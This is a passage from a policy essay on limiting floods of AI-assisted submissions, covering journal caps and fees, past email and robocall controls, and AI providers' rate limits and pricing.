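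No institution has tried the score, so Naito had to guess how much load it would remove and how long it would work. If its effect fades within about six years, Flow-by-Flow does better than hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations. Naito thinks applicants may learn to beat the score in one or two years, since AI can easily rewrite a document to fit a set of limits. The limit on submissions would then have to provide most of the reduction in load. In simulations where the review time per item didn't grow, that limit was enough to prevent overload for all 30 years.

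That last result depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that total volume doubles and then stays constant. In practice, a cap on each person does not limit the total, which can keep growing as more people start to submit.

In mathematics, submissions seem to have grown both because more people submitted papers and because people submitted more papers each. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* found that the share of active authors with at least five submissions in eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. The number of such authors rose by 81.6%, which implies that the number of active authors grew by about 17%. Even a strict cap would have stopped only the growth from people submitting more papers each.

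### Ten papers and two slots

A receiver could reduce its load by charging a fee for each submission instead of setting a cap. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this kind of choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who sets a price can't be sure how much people will do, and fixing the quantity makes the cost to them uncertain instead. Weitzman found that fixing the quantity is safer when the harm rises steeply beyond some point, as it may in an office whose staff can read only 5,000 letters.

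In *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, the economist Steve Lawford removes this uncertainty by setting the fee so that it produces the same expected load as the cap. He then asks which gives reviewers better papers.

Suppose each author has ten papers they could submit, each with a quality drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With a cap of two, each author submits their best two. On average, the best has a quality of 10/11 and the second best 9/11, so the mean quality of submitted papers is about 0.864.

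Now suppose there is no cap, but every author pays the same fee and responds by submitting only papers better than 0.8. A fifth of the papers pass that mark, so authors still submit two each on average. The quality of those papers is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, so their mean quality is 0.9.

The fee does better than the cap because it makes the number of papers each author submits depend on how many good ones they have. About 38% of authors have fewer than two papers above 0.8, and the cap lets them submit two anyway. About 32% have more than two, and the cap makes them hold good papers back.

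But a fee doesn't affect everyone equally. A professor with a grant may hardly notice $100, while a student in a poor country may have to give up a week's income. The professor will then submit weaker papers than the student will. The table shows what happens when half the authors are more sensitive to the fee than the other half.

| Rule | Papers per author | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of two | 2 | 0.864 |
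| Fee; everyone submits papers above 0.8 | 2 on average | 0.900 |
| Fee; half submit above 0.7, half above 0.9 | 3 and 1 on average | 0.875 |
| Fee; half submit above 0.65, half above 0.95 | 3.5 and 0.5 on average | 0.844 |

In the last row, reviewers spend most of their time on papers by people who can easily afford the fee, including some papers of quality 0.65, while other authors don't submit papers of quality 0.94. Lawford shows that the cap does at least as well as the fee once authors differ enough in their sensitivity to the fee, which happens when the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) reaches about 0.151. With two equal groups, this corresponds to one group submitting papers above 0.68 and the other submitting papers above 0.92.

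Authors' incomes around the world surely differ by much more than 15%, which favours the cap. Discounts for poorer authors would narrow the gap, and Fourie found that 88 of 500 economics journals offer waivers to authors in low-income countries. The fee does better than in the table if poorer authors tend to have weaker papers, because it then gives more of the reviewers' time to strong authors, but it does worse if many of the best papers come from students without grants.

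AI makes the problem with fees worse by giving each author more papers to choose from. The journal must raise its fee to keep the same load, and eventually the fee exceeds what even a perfect paper is worth to the more sensitive authors. In one of Lawford's examples, half of the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the rest. When everyone has ten papers, the sensitive half submit 0.4 papers each on average. With twelve, they submit none, and the other half submit four each. The mean quality is then 0.833, compared with 0.885 under a cap of two.

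As the number of papers per author grows further, the difference in quality between the two rules shrinks towards zero, because even the authors who can pay submit only excellent work. The sensitive authors remain shut out, though they are shut out completely only if there is an upper limit on what a paper can be worth. Without one, a poor author would occasionally have a paper good enough to justify any fee.

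All of these figures assume that everyone has more papers than slots. In mathematics, a cap of four submissions over eight months would have left about 96% of authors in 2026 unaffected. Such a cap gives most authors no reason to choose between their papers and may reduce the total number of submissions only a little, whereas a fee applies to every paper, including an author's first.

### Where the turned-away papers go

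Journals charged submission fees long before generative AI. Fourie surveyed 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charge one, with a median fee of $143. Fees are more common near the top of the ranking, where 34 of the first 50 journals charge one, compared with one of the last 50. Of the 29 journals whose fees Fourie could compare directly with 2019, 23 had raised them and one had lowered them.

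Long waits also deter authors from submitting, because an author may normally send a paper to only one journal at a time. A journal that takes a year to decide places a large burden on authors even if it charges nothing. If it speeds up its decisions, it may need a higher fee to keep its queue the same length.

A rejected paper usually goes to another journal. Fourie models this with a chain of up to five journals. If half of rejected authors try again each time, a paper passes through 1.94 journals on average:

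1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 ≈ 1.94

If every author resubmits after each rejection, a paper rejected everywhere passes through five journals. A fee at the first journal reduces total reviewing work only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose ones that ask for fewer reports. If they start with the second journal instead, its queue grows as the first journal's shrinks. A cap can have the same effect, since an author with eight papers over the limit may send them to a journal without a cap.

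Nobody yet knows how many authors give up and how many submit to another journal. Fourie's census shows what journals charge but doesn't track papers from one journal to the next. Finding out would require journals to share records from before and after a change in fees.

Unlike a cap, a fee raises money that could pay for reviewers. If half of the submissions go to reviewers, and each of those gets two reports, a journal that charges $143 per submission could pay $143 per report. Because its income would grow in proportion to submissions, reviewing capacity could in principle grow by the same percentage as load, which would prevent Naito's overload. This works only if the journal can find enough qualified people willing to review more for pay. Only ten of the journals in the census report paying reviewers in some form, and posted fees don't measure how reviewers respond to payment.

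### Weak papers that look strong

Lopez-Lira and Seyfi's *One Prompt, One Paper* (2026) has the most favourable result for fees. It works out the best fee and review capacity for a journal when AI increases submissions. According to Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), it shows that well-chosen fees can prevent the increase from making people worse off overall. To set such a fee, however, the journal has to know a good deal about how authors will respond.

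Achim's own model gives a reason why a cap or an ordinary fee may not be enough. Researchers in the model know how good their work is, but the editor can see only its scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is. When elaborate papers take a lot of effort, weak researchers seldom find them worth writing, so the editor can use scope to decide which papers deserve a thorough review. AI reduces that effort, and weak researchers begin to imitate strong ones.

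The editor can respond by asking for more elaborate papers, which take longer to review, or by treating strong and weak researchers more alike. Either way, reviewers eventually verify less knowledge per hour. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want their time to be useful, so some stop reviewing. Beyond a certain level of technology, both reviewer time and verified knowledge stop rising and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

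Capacity doesn't depend on what arrives in Naito's model, but in Achim's, a rise in impressive papers that take little effort to produce can reduce C. The number of researchers stays the same and each submits one paper, so a cap of one paper per person would not prevent the loss.

A flat fee doesn't stop weak researchers from imitating strong work either. It may deter some of them from submitting, but those who do submit pay the same whether they imitate or not. A fee that rises with a paper's scope makes imitation expensive again. In Achim's example with two kinds of researcher, the right scale of fees can restore the result the editor would get by seeing quality directly. Naito's charge on length was meant to cover the reviewers' work, but Achim's example suggests that such a charge could also help editors tell strong papers from weak ones. However, strong researchers would have to pay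 more too, and journals now mostly charge flat fees.

The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is mixed. Achim cites a large submission system whose reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number accepted probably didn't fall. The model also measures only the knowledge that review establishes. Society could still be better off, because research costs less to produce.

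Another proposal is to charge specifically for the use of AI. In the *AI and Publication Commons* model, a journal that can observe AI use gets the best possible result by charging for both submissions and AI use, and by paying reviewers. If the journal can't observe AI use, it can set up two tracks and let authors with AI-assisted papers choose between them. The second case is more realistic, since receivers usually can't tell which tool produced a text.

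### Rankings, names and helpers

A cap improves quality only if authors know which of their papers are best. If they chose two of their ten at random, the cap would still cut the load by 80%, but the mean quality would be 0.5. Lawford cites evidence that authors are bad at judging their chances of acceptance but fairly good at ranking their own papers. In a survey at one large computer science conference, authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance, though the conference accepted about 25% of papers. At another, the machine-learning conference ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

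A cap has an advantage over a fee because it only requires authors to rank their papers. To decide whether to pay a fee, authors have to estimate what each paper is worth, and overconfident ones will submit too many. But authors finish their papers at different times. Under a cap of two, someone who has used both slots by March has none left for a better paper in May, so the real gain from a cap is probably smaller than in the model.

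Caps also depend on each name belonging to a different real person. Under a cap of two, an author with ten papers and five names can submit them all without having to choose. False names don't change what an author pays under a flat fee, since ten submissions cost the same under one name as under five, but they lower the total if each person's first submission is free or later ones are charged more. Naito therefore insists that any cap come with identity checks, which a journal that has never asked for identification would have to introduce.

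Real people can also submit on each other's behalf. If the cap applies only to the person who submits, four co-authors with a cap of two each can take turns submitting eight joint papers. A journal could count each paper against every co-author's allowance, but Lawford points out that this may discourage people from working together.

Strangers could sell their places too. Most people don't use their full allowance, so places might be cheap. If such sales became common, the cap would work much like a fee, except that the money would go to people with spare places instead of the journal. With Naito's waiting rooms, each extra submission would take more of a helper's time, so recruiting helpers would not reduce the time needed per submission.

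Outside publishing, it may not make sense to ask people to choose their best items. A resident with three letters about the library loses little by sending only the best one, but a family entitled to three benefits needs to file all three claims. A cap of two would deny them one benefit, and a fee might keep the poorest families from claiming any.

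## What controlled spam by email and telephone

Caps and fees on AI-assisted work are recent, but email hosts and telephone companies have spent more than thirty years dealing with messages that cost almost nothing to send. Researchers have measured what spammers earned and identified who handled their money.

### Postage paid in computer time

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed limiting junk email by requiring the sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message (*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, 1993). Someone who writes a few emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but no computer could solve enough puzzles to send millions.

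Hashcash, which the programmer Adam Back invented independently in 1997, is the best-known version. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and puts them through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of binary digits. The computer keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts, so twenty zeros take about a million. The receiver can check the number in one attempt, and it is useless for any other address.

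In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer on the internet sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which would have needed an exemption.

Suppose first that a spammer buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers were paying about 0.005 cents per email at the time, but they had once paid 0.1 cents and could probably have afforded it again. At 0.1 cents, a computer has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. The puzzle must therefore take at least

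86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 2,000 emails = 43 seconds

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers, which they could take over with viruses. They assumed a million such machines. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so keeping spam down to 1% of that number would leave 250 million spam emails, or 250 per machine:

86,400 seconds ÷ 250 emails = 346 seconds

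At that rate, the average computer would need almost six hours to send its 60 legitimate emails.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most emails per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average legitimate use | 33 times, or 8 times if honest senders have slower computers | 4 times |
| Real customers who sent more than 8 or 4 times the average | 0.62% | 1.56% |

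The last row comes from a large British internet provider's records of about 50,000 customers on one weekday. Most sent few emails, but a small number sent a great many. The hourly figures were worse, because many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending. A limit of 11 emails an hour would have delayed 13% of customers, and a limit of 83 would have delayed 5%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle for every email could work only if spammers had to do vastly more work than honest senders. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

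Hijacked computers gave spammers a way round the puzzle, much as open-weight models give users a way round a provider's rate limit. The puzzle would also do little to reduce volume that comes from many senders. If the council from the earlier example demanded 346 seconds of computing per letter, a resident with three letters would need to run a computer for about 17 minutes. That would deter few people who cared about the library, and nearly all of the 30,000 letters would still arrive.

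### Easier puzzles for trusted senders

Laurie and Clayton had tested only a puzzle that was equally hard for every sender. In 2007 Debin Liu, a doctoral student at Indiana University, proposed in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* that the difficulty should depend on the sender's record. New senders would get a hard puzzle, which would become easy once they had sent several legitimate emails. A single detected spam email would make it hard again for some time. Strictness towards newcomers made sense because, according to one security company, more than 95% of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious.

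In Liu's simulation, sending a spam email took an average of 349 seconds of computing time, and sending a legitimate one took 52 seconds. At those rates, a spammer's computer could send about 250 emails a day and an honest person's about 1,660, which is nearly 28 times the daily average in Laurie and Clayton's estimate.

Liu assumed that a filter would recognise 99% of spam and wrongly flag only 1% of legitimate email. A receiver with a filter that accurate could simply reject the spam. The puzzle would mainly help honest senders whose email was wrongly flagged, because they could solve it instead of losing their email. Liu also assumed that everyone would adopt the scheme at once, and acknowledged that this is extremely rare in practice.

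Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, likewise proposed using existing filters to decide which emails should require more computation. Adam Back was already using Hashcash similarly in 2004, to rescue legitimate email that a filter might otherwise have thrown away rather than to demand a solved puzzle from everyone. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that combining proof of work with filters might change the calculation, but said it introduced many complications.

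### Bonds that the reader can keep

An advantage of charging money is that spammers can't pay with a stranger's computer unless they also steal money. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a refundable charge called an attention bond. The recipient decides how much money a stranger must put at risk to reach them, and either returns or keeps it after reading the message. An old friend would normally get the bond back, while an advertiser who wrote to a million uninterested people would lose a million bonds.

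The sender usually knows what a message contains before the recipient does. A bond makes senders use that knowledge, because those who expect to annoy people also expect to lose their money. A bond can even do better than a perfect filter. Suppose an advertisement is worth 10 cents to its sender but wastes 2 cents' worth of the reader's time. A perfect filter working for the reader would block it. With a 3-cent bond, which the reader keeps, the sender gains 7 cents and the reader gains 1.

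But recipients may demand too large a bond. Suppose messages are equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 cents to their senders, and cost the reader 1 cent on average. If sending is free and readers keep every bond, the paper's formulas show that a 1-cent bond maximizes the combined gain of senders and readers. A reader maximizing only their own gain would ask for 5.5 cents, which would stop 55% of the messages instead of 10%.

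Loder and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to pay to send email sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully, but the recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. In 2006 Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. Marshall Van Alstyne, who co-invented the bond, told BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* that the charge would probably reduce fraudulent email but increase advertising from companies that could afford it.

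Bonds need a payment system that covers every sender and recipient. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that such a system would cost billions of dollars and become a constant source of fraud. Neither bonds nor universal puzzles came into use for email, so there is no record of how either would have worked on a large scale.

A public office that required bonds could return the money for every sincere letter so that poor residents would not end up paying, but they would still need the money at the start. With their bonds returned, the 10,000 sincere residents in the example would also have little reason to write fewer letters.

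### What 350 million emails sold

Whether a charge deters a spammer depends on how much each email earns. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured this in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions from Storm's operators, and changed the links in some of the outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The copy recorded attempted purchases but took no payment details. The researchers sent no additional spam.

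Over 26 days in 2008, they followed 347.6 million emails advertising an online pharmacy.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The campaign therefore made one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, but sending the spam would have cost more than $25,000 at the reported market price of just under $80 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't have to pay that price. They estimate that the whole campaign, of which they saw about 1.5%, took in around $7,000 a day.

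Revenue came to about 0.003 cents per email that reached a mail server. A charge of 0.01 cents on each of those emails would have been about three times that revenue, if the operators had been unable to avoid paying. A business that writes to 1,000 customers would have paid 10 cents. A charge might therefore have deterred spammers without burdening legitimate senders, whereas Laurie and Clayton could not find a puzzle difficulty that would do both. But Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their sales figures to other campaigns, and the figures rest on only 28 purchases.

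A tiny charge would also do little about AI-assisted stories or benefit claims, which can bring their senders hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues (2011) looked for the stage of the spam business that would be hardest for spammers to replace. They collected three months of spam from several sources, traced the web addresses and servers behind it, and found out which banks received the money by making more than 100 purchases from the advertised shops.

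Banks were harder for spammers to replace than web addresses or servers. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software in the study. One company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but spammers could buy a new address for under a dollar from many others. Servers were also cheap and plentiful. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one new bank.

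Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks that issue credit cards refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could keep the list of these banks up to date with a modest number of test purchases, probably faster than spammers could open new accounts. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the parent company of one of the banks had confirmed dropping the customer in question. It also warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and that much spam did not directly sell anything.

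The same approach could work against a firm that charges thousands of people for AI-written claims, since the firm also needs a way to take payments. It would not work against residents who write to the council themselves, because their letters involve no payments.

### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times the $200 million or so that spammers and the shops they advertised took in worldwide. The cost estimate includes the technology people buy to fight spam and the time they spend on the spam that gets through, as Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains in comments on the paper.

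The ratio is a strong reason to control spam even at considerable expense, since society would lose very little if the business disappeared. But it doesn't show which control is best, and Rao and Reiley caution that proposals often overlook how well spammers adapt. Removing one spammer also doesn't save a hundred times that spammer's revenue, because email hosts must keep running their filters for all the others.

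The ratio could be far lower for AI-assisted submissions. For example, a valid benefit claim that brings a family $3,000 may be worth much more than the cost of the hour an official spends processing it.

### Filters

Filters didn't need cooperation from senders, so each email host could introduce them on its own. Some block addresses that have sent spam before, and others classify messages by their content. A large host can also see the same message arriving in thousands of inboxes and learn from users who mark it as spam.

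Kanich and colleagues tested filters by adding their own email accounts to Storm's lists of targets. For the pharmacy campaign, about one email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A filtering device in the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. These figures cover a single campaign over a short period and don't count legitimate emails that the filters blocked by mistake.

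Spammers kept adapting, sending their emails through hijacked computers when hosts began to block known spam addresses, and changing the spelling of words that filters looked for. Loder and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 600 billion billion ways to disguise the word "Viagra", and reports that spammers sometimes reacted to a change in filters within two hours. Filters also gave spammers a reason to send more, since a smaller share of each mailing got through.

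Filtering nevertheless has the best record of the email controls. Rao and Reiley believe that spam would have cost far more without private spending on anti-spam technology. Users of a well-filtered account see little of the spam sent to them. Filters mainly protected readers' time and did much less to reduce the total volume of spam, which remained enormous.

A council or journal can't easily copy a large email host's methods. Gmail compares messages sent to a vast number of people, while a council or journal sees only its own inbox. An organised campaign may send a different letter to every office, so each office has little to compare.

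### The law against spam

The American CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, allows unsolicited advertising by email if the message has honest sender details, an honest subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out. Senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Regulators, states and internet providers can sue under the Act, but recipients can't.

Compliance with the Act depended greatly on the sender. MX Logic, a filtering company, found that only about 3% of the unsolicited commercial email it examined in 2004 complied. In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission tested 100 large online shops and found that 89% honoured requests to stop sending. Well-known shops have a reputation and an address where a regulator can reach them, unlike spammers hiding behind hijacked computers. The samples also differed, because MX Logic examined the kind of email that people buy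 filters to avoid.

The criminologist Alex Kigerl later analysed about two million spam emails from before and after the Act and found no observable effect on the amount of spam. The emails came from a single archive, so they may not represent spam as a whole. Even if everyone had obeyed the Act, it probably would not have reduced volume much, because it let companies send advertising until each recipient objected.

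### Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders

Large email hosts can enforce rules on senders whom a regulator can't find, because the hosts can refuse to deliver their email. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced such rules, which began to take effect in February 2024. Google applies its strictest rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more emails a day to personal Gmail accounts.

These senders must prove which web domain, such as a company's address, their email comes from. They use three standards:

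- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send email for a domain.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, which the receiving host checks with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and tells the host what the owner wants done with email that fails.

Advertisers must also let people unsubscribe with one click and must act on the request within two days. Bulk senders must keep the share of their emails that users report as spam below 0.3%, or fewer than 300 complaints per 100,000 emails.

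Authentication alone does not stop spam, because a spammer can buy a domain, sign every email correctly and pass all three checks. But the signature lets the host connect complaints to a particular domain, and it stops spammers from exploiting a bank's reputation. The signature identifies who takes responsibility for an email, whereas a provenance signal for AI content would show how the text was made.

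Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the change, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. It also said that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended practices. This is good evidence that the rules changed how companies send email. However, the 65% drop includes messages that senders still send but now sign, so it doesn't measure how much email or spam decreased.

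The hosts have since become stricter. Google at first delayed some non-compliant email with temporary errors, then began rejecting a share of it in April 2024. In November 2025 it increased both temporary and permanent rejections. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025, again for domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day.

The rules work because a company that wants to reach the public can't avoid Gmail. A sender who switches to another email service still has to meet the rules of the recipient's provider. The rules restrict bulk senders without delaying people who send a few emails. The complaint limit also allows large mailings that recipients want, because it caps the share of emails reported as spam rather than the total number sent.

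### Who is calling?

An email host can examine a message before the recipient sees it, but a telephone company has to decide before the caller says anything whether to let the phone ring. The company can look at the caller's number and pattern of calls, but internet calling made it easy to display a false number. Blocking a number achieves little if the caller can show a different one each time.

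STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards for signing caller identity. It works as follows:

1. The caller's telephone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. It creates a small digital record with the calling number, the number called, the time and one of three ratings, and signs it with a secret key.
3. The record travels with the call through any other companies on the route.
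4. The recipient's telephone company uses a public certificate to check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it.

An "A" rating means the signing company knows the customer and knows that they have the right to use the number. A "B" means the company knows the customer but can't confirm their right to use the number. A "C" means only that the company knows where the call entered its network. Even a call rated "A" can be fraudulent if the fraudster has their own number.

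A call normally loses its signature when it passes through older equipment that does not use internet technology. TransNexus, which sells software to telephone companies, found in 2024 that only about two calls in five were still signed when they arrived.

Congress made the system compulsory with the TRACED Act of December 2019. The Act told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of telephone networks within 18 months, and the general deadline became 30 June 2021. Many small companies had until June 2023. Companies with older networks had to take reasonable steps towards another form of authentication. No company could add a separate charge for authentication to customers' bills. The Act also provided for an industry group that traces suspicious calls back from company to company, and raised the possible penalty for intentional illegal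 robocalls by up to $10,000 a call.

The FCC also requires telephone companies to register and describe how they prevent illegal robocalls. Other companies may not accept calls directly from a company that is not on the register. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the register at once. A company that carries illegal calls for profit therefore risks losing access to the rest of the network, even if nobody can find the customers who made them.

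### A price on each illegal call

People who receive illegal calls can also sue. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use automatic diallers or recorded or artificial voices. A successful plaintiff can recover $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. Ten thousand illegal calls could cost the caller between $5 million and $15 million. Damages rise with volume, as a fee would, but callers pay only if somebody identifies them, wins the case and collects the money.

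The same law provided for a national register of people who do not want sales calls. The register contained more than 100 million numbers by August 2005, according to Loder and colleagues, who contrast it with the poor early results of CAN-SPAM. A register works on companies willing to consult it, so it makes little difference to fraudsters abroad.

A company can misuse the signatures, as Lingo Telecom did. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, and another company placed them through Lingo, which signed them with an A although the caller had no right to use the number.

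The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to follow stricter rules, including one that it may give an A only when it supplied the customer's number. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million separately. The signature had not kept the calls from reaching voters, because the recipients' telephone companies could verify only that Lingo had vouched for the calls. But the signature identified Lingo, which made it much easier to hold the company responsible.

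AI supplied only the voice in Kramer's calls. They would have broken the rules on false numbers even with a human impersonator, and several thousand calls is few for robocalling. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the 1991 Act, so the existing damages apply to calls that use them.

### Fifty billion calls a year

YouMail, a company that offers call blocking, estimates the number of robocalls in the United States from calls to its own users.

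| Year | Estimated robocalls |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 58.5 billion |
| 2020 | 45.9 billion |
| 2021 | 50.5 billion |
| 2022 | 50.3 billion |
| 2023 | 55.0 billion |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion |

The largest fall came in 2020, when call centres were closing because of the pandemic and most companies did not yet have to sign calls. After the deadline in 2021, the total stayed about level and then rose. It was 10% lower in 2024 than in 2019 but 5% higher than in 2021, so the apparent effect of the TRACED Act depends on the starting year.

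The total also includes calls that people want, such as pharmacy reminders, so scam and sales calls can rise when the total does not. The consumer group U.S. PIRG, using YouMail's data, counted about 2.6 billion scam and sales calls a month in the first nine months of 2025, roughly 20% more than in 2024.

None of these figures shows how many calls there would have been without the law. Illegal calling might have grown much faster if nobody had signed or traced calls. Or the law may have had little effect, and blocking apps, court cases and a move from calls to text messages may have kept the numbers down. The later deadline for small companies offers a better test. Researchers could compare the illegal calls that investigators traced to small and large companies before and after each deadline. They would have to allow for callers who moved from large companies to small ones, because such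 moves would not reduce the total.

### Wanted messages and owed replies

Filters suit email partly because so much of it is unwanted. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average person received about 80 spam and 45 legitimate emails a day in 2004. A filter that removed 99% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate email would cut the daily total from about 125 to about 45, a reduction of almost two thirds.

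Now suppose that 95% of the council's 30,000 letters are sincere. The same filter would remove nearly all of the 1,500 bad letters and 285 of the good ones. About 28,200 letters would remain, more than five times what the staff can read. A more accurate filter would remove fewer good letters, leaving the staff with even more to read.

An email host can also put a message in a spam folder without telling the sender, but many public institutions have to answer, give reasons or consider an appeal. If the 285 letters were benefit claims and each wrongly rejected person appealed, handling the appeals at an hour each would take about a third of the office's 833 staff hours for the month. Giving reasons can also teach senders how a filter works, which Clarke can avoid by keeping the criteria of the *Clarkesworld* filter secret.

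## What model providers' own records show

A model provider can refuse to write a company's email, just as Gmail can refuse to deliver it. The leading providers publish their prices and limits, and explain what the limits are for. They also sometimes describe customers they have banned, and some of these cases show how a provider finds out that a customer is flooding other people with AI output.

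### Limits that rise with payment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assign each customer of their programming interfaces to a usage tier. The tier determines how many requests and tokens the customer may use per minute and how much it may spend per month. Customers usually move up automatically as they spend more or build up a history of use. OpenAI had these paid tiers in late November 2026:

| Tier | Total purchases needed | Monthly usage limit | Tokens per minute on Luna, the cheapest model |
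|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 2 million |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 10 million |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 180 million |

A customer who has bought $500 of credit can therefore use 400 times as much per month as one who has bought $5. Google also makes customers wait for higher tiers. In July 2026, customers had to have paid $100 and waited three days after their first payment to reach its second paid tier, and $1,000 and 30 days to reach its third. On the lowest paid tier, a customer could spend at most $10 in any ten minutes. The waiting periods make a new account less useful to a spammer. Anthropic also starts new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud and abuse.

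OpenAI says it sets its limits to prevent abuse, give customers fair access and manage the load on its computers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding its interface with requests in order to disrupt the service. Google gives similar reasons. The limits mainly protect the provider and its other customers, and none of the three companies mentions the capacity of whoever receives the text.

OpenAI comes closest to protecting receivers in its advice to businesses that build on its models. It suggests they limit each user's daily, weekly or monthly use, and block or review anyone who exceeds the limit. It also suggests offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to trusted customers. The maker of a letter-writing app could apply these restrictions more sensibly than OpenAI, because it knows its users are writing letters and may know where they are sending them.

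A ban goes further than a rate limit because it stops all use from an account. The provider closes the account or disables its key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software. Both controls apply to accounts rather than people, so a determined organisation can spread its use across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that rival AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities.

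### Discounts for bulk work

The providers offer discounts for bulk work instead of volume pricing. OpenAI's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Pricing* both list a half-price rate for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. The discount is technically for waiting, since the provider can do the work when its computers are less busy, but people with thousands of letters to write are more likely to use it than people with one. All 30,000 letters to the council would fit into a single batch on any of Anthropic's standard tiers.

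Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts with large customers. Both companies charge much less to process instructions that a customer has sent recently, which helps anyone who reuses one long prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes that model as designed for high-volume work. OpenAI charges more per token when a single request is extremely long, but a letter is far too short to incur the higher rate.

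These discounts also serve legitimate uses that add no work for receiving institutions, such as a hospital summarising its records or a company translating its manuals. But to discourage volume, a provider would have to reverse much of its pricing.

### A thousand letters for 33 cents

Anthropic estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 500-word letter takes about 667 tokens. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives a price of $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. The letter therefore costs

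667 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00033

A thousand letters cost 33 cents. A 200-word prompt for each would add about 8%. If the model also used 2,000 tokens to reason before writing each letter, the total would rise to $1.33.

The next table leaves out prompts and reasoning, and assumes that an hour of human work costs $20.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 1,000 letters | Price rise needed to reach $20 |
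|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.33 | 60 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | $3.33 | 6 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $13.33 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | $33.33 | Already above it |

A thousand letters from one of the most expensive models thus already cost more than an hour of human work. That is still very cheap, because a person taking 20 minutes per letter would need 333 hours, at a cost of $6,667, or 20,000 times Luna's price. If Luna's price rose 60-fold, a letter would still cost only 2 cents, and three letters would cost a resident 6 cents.

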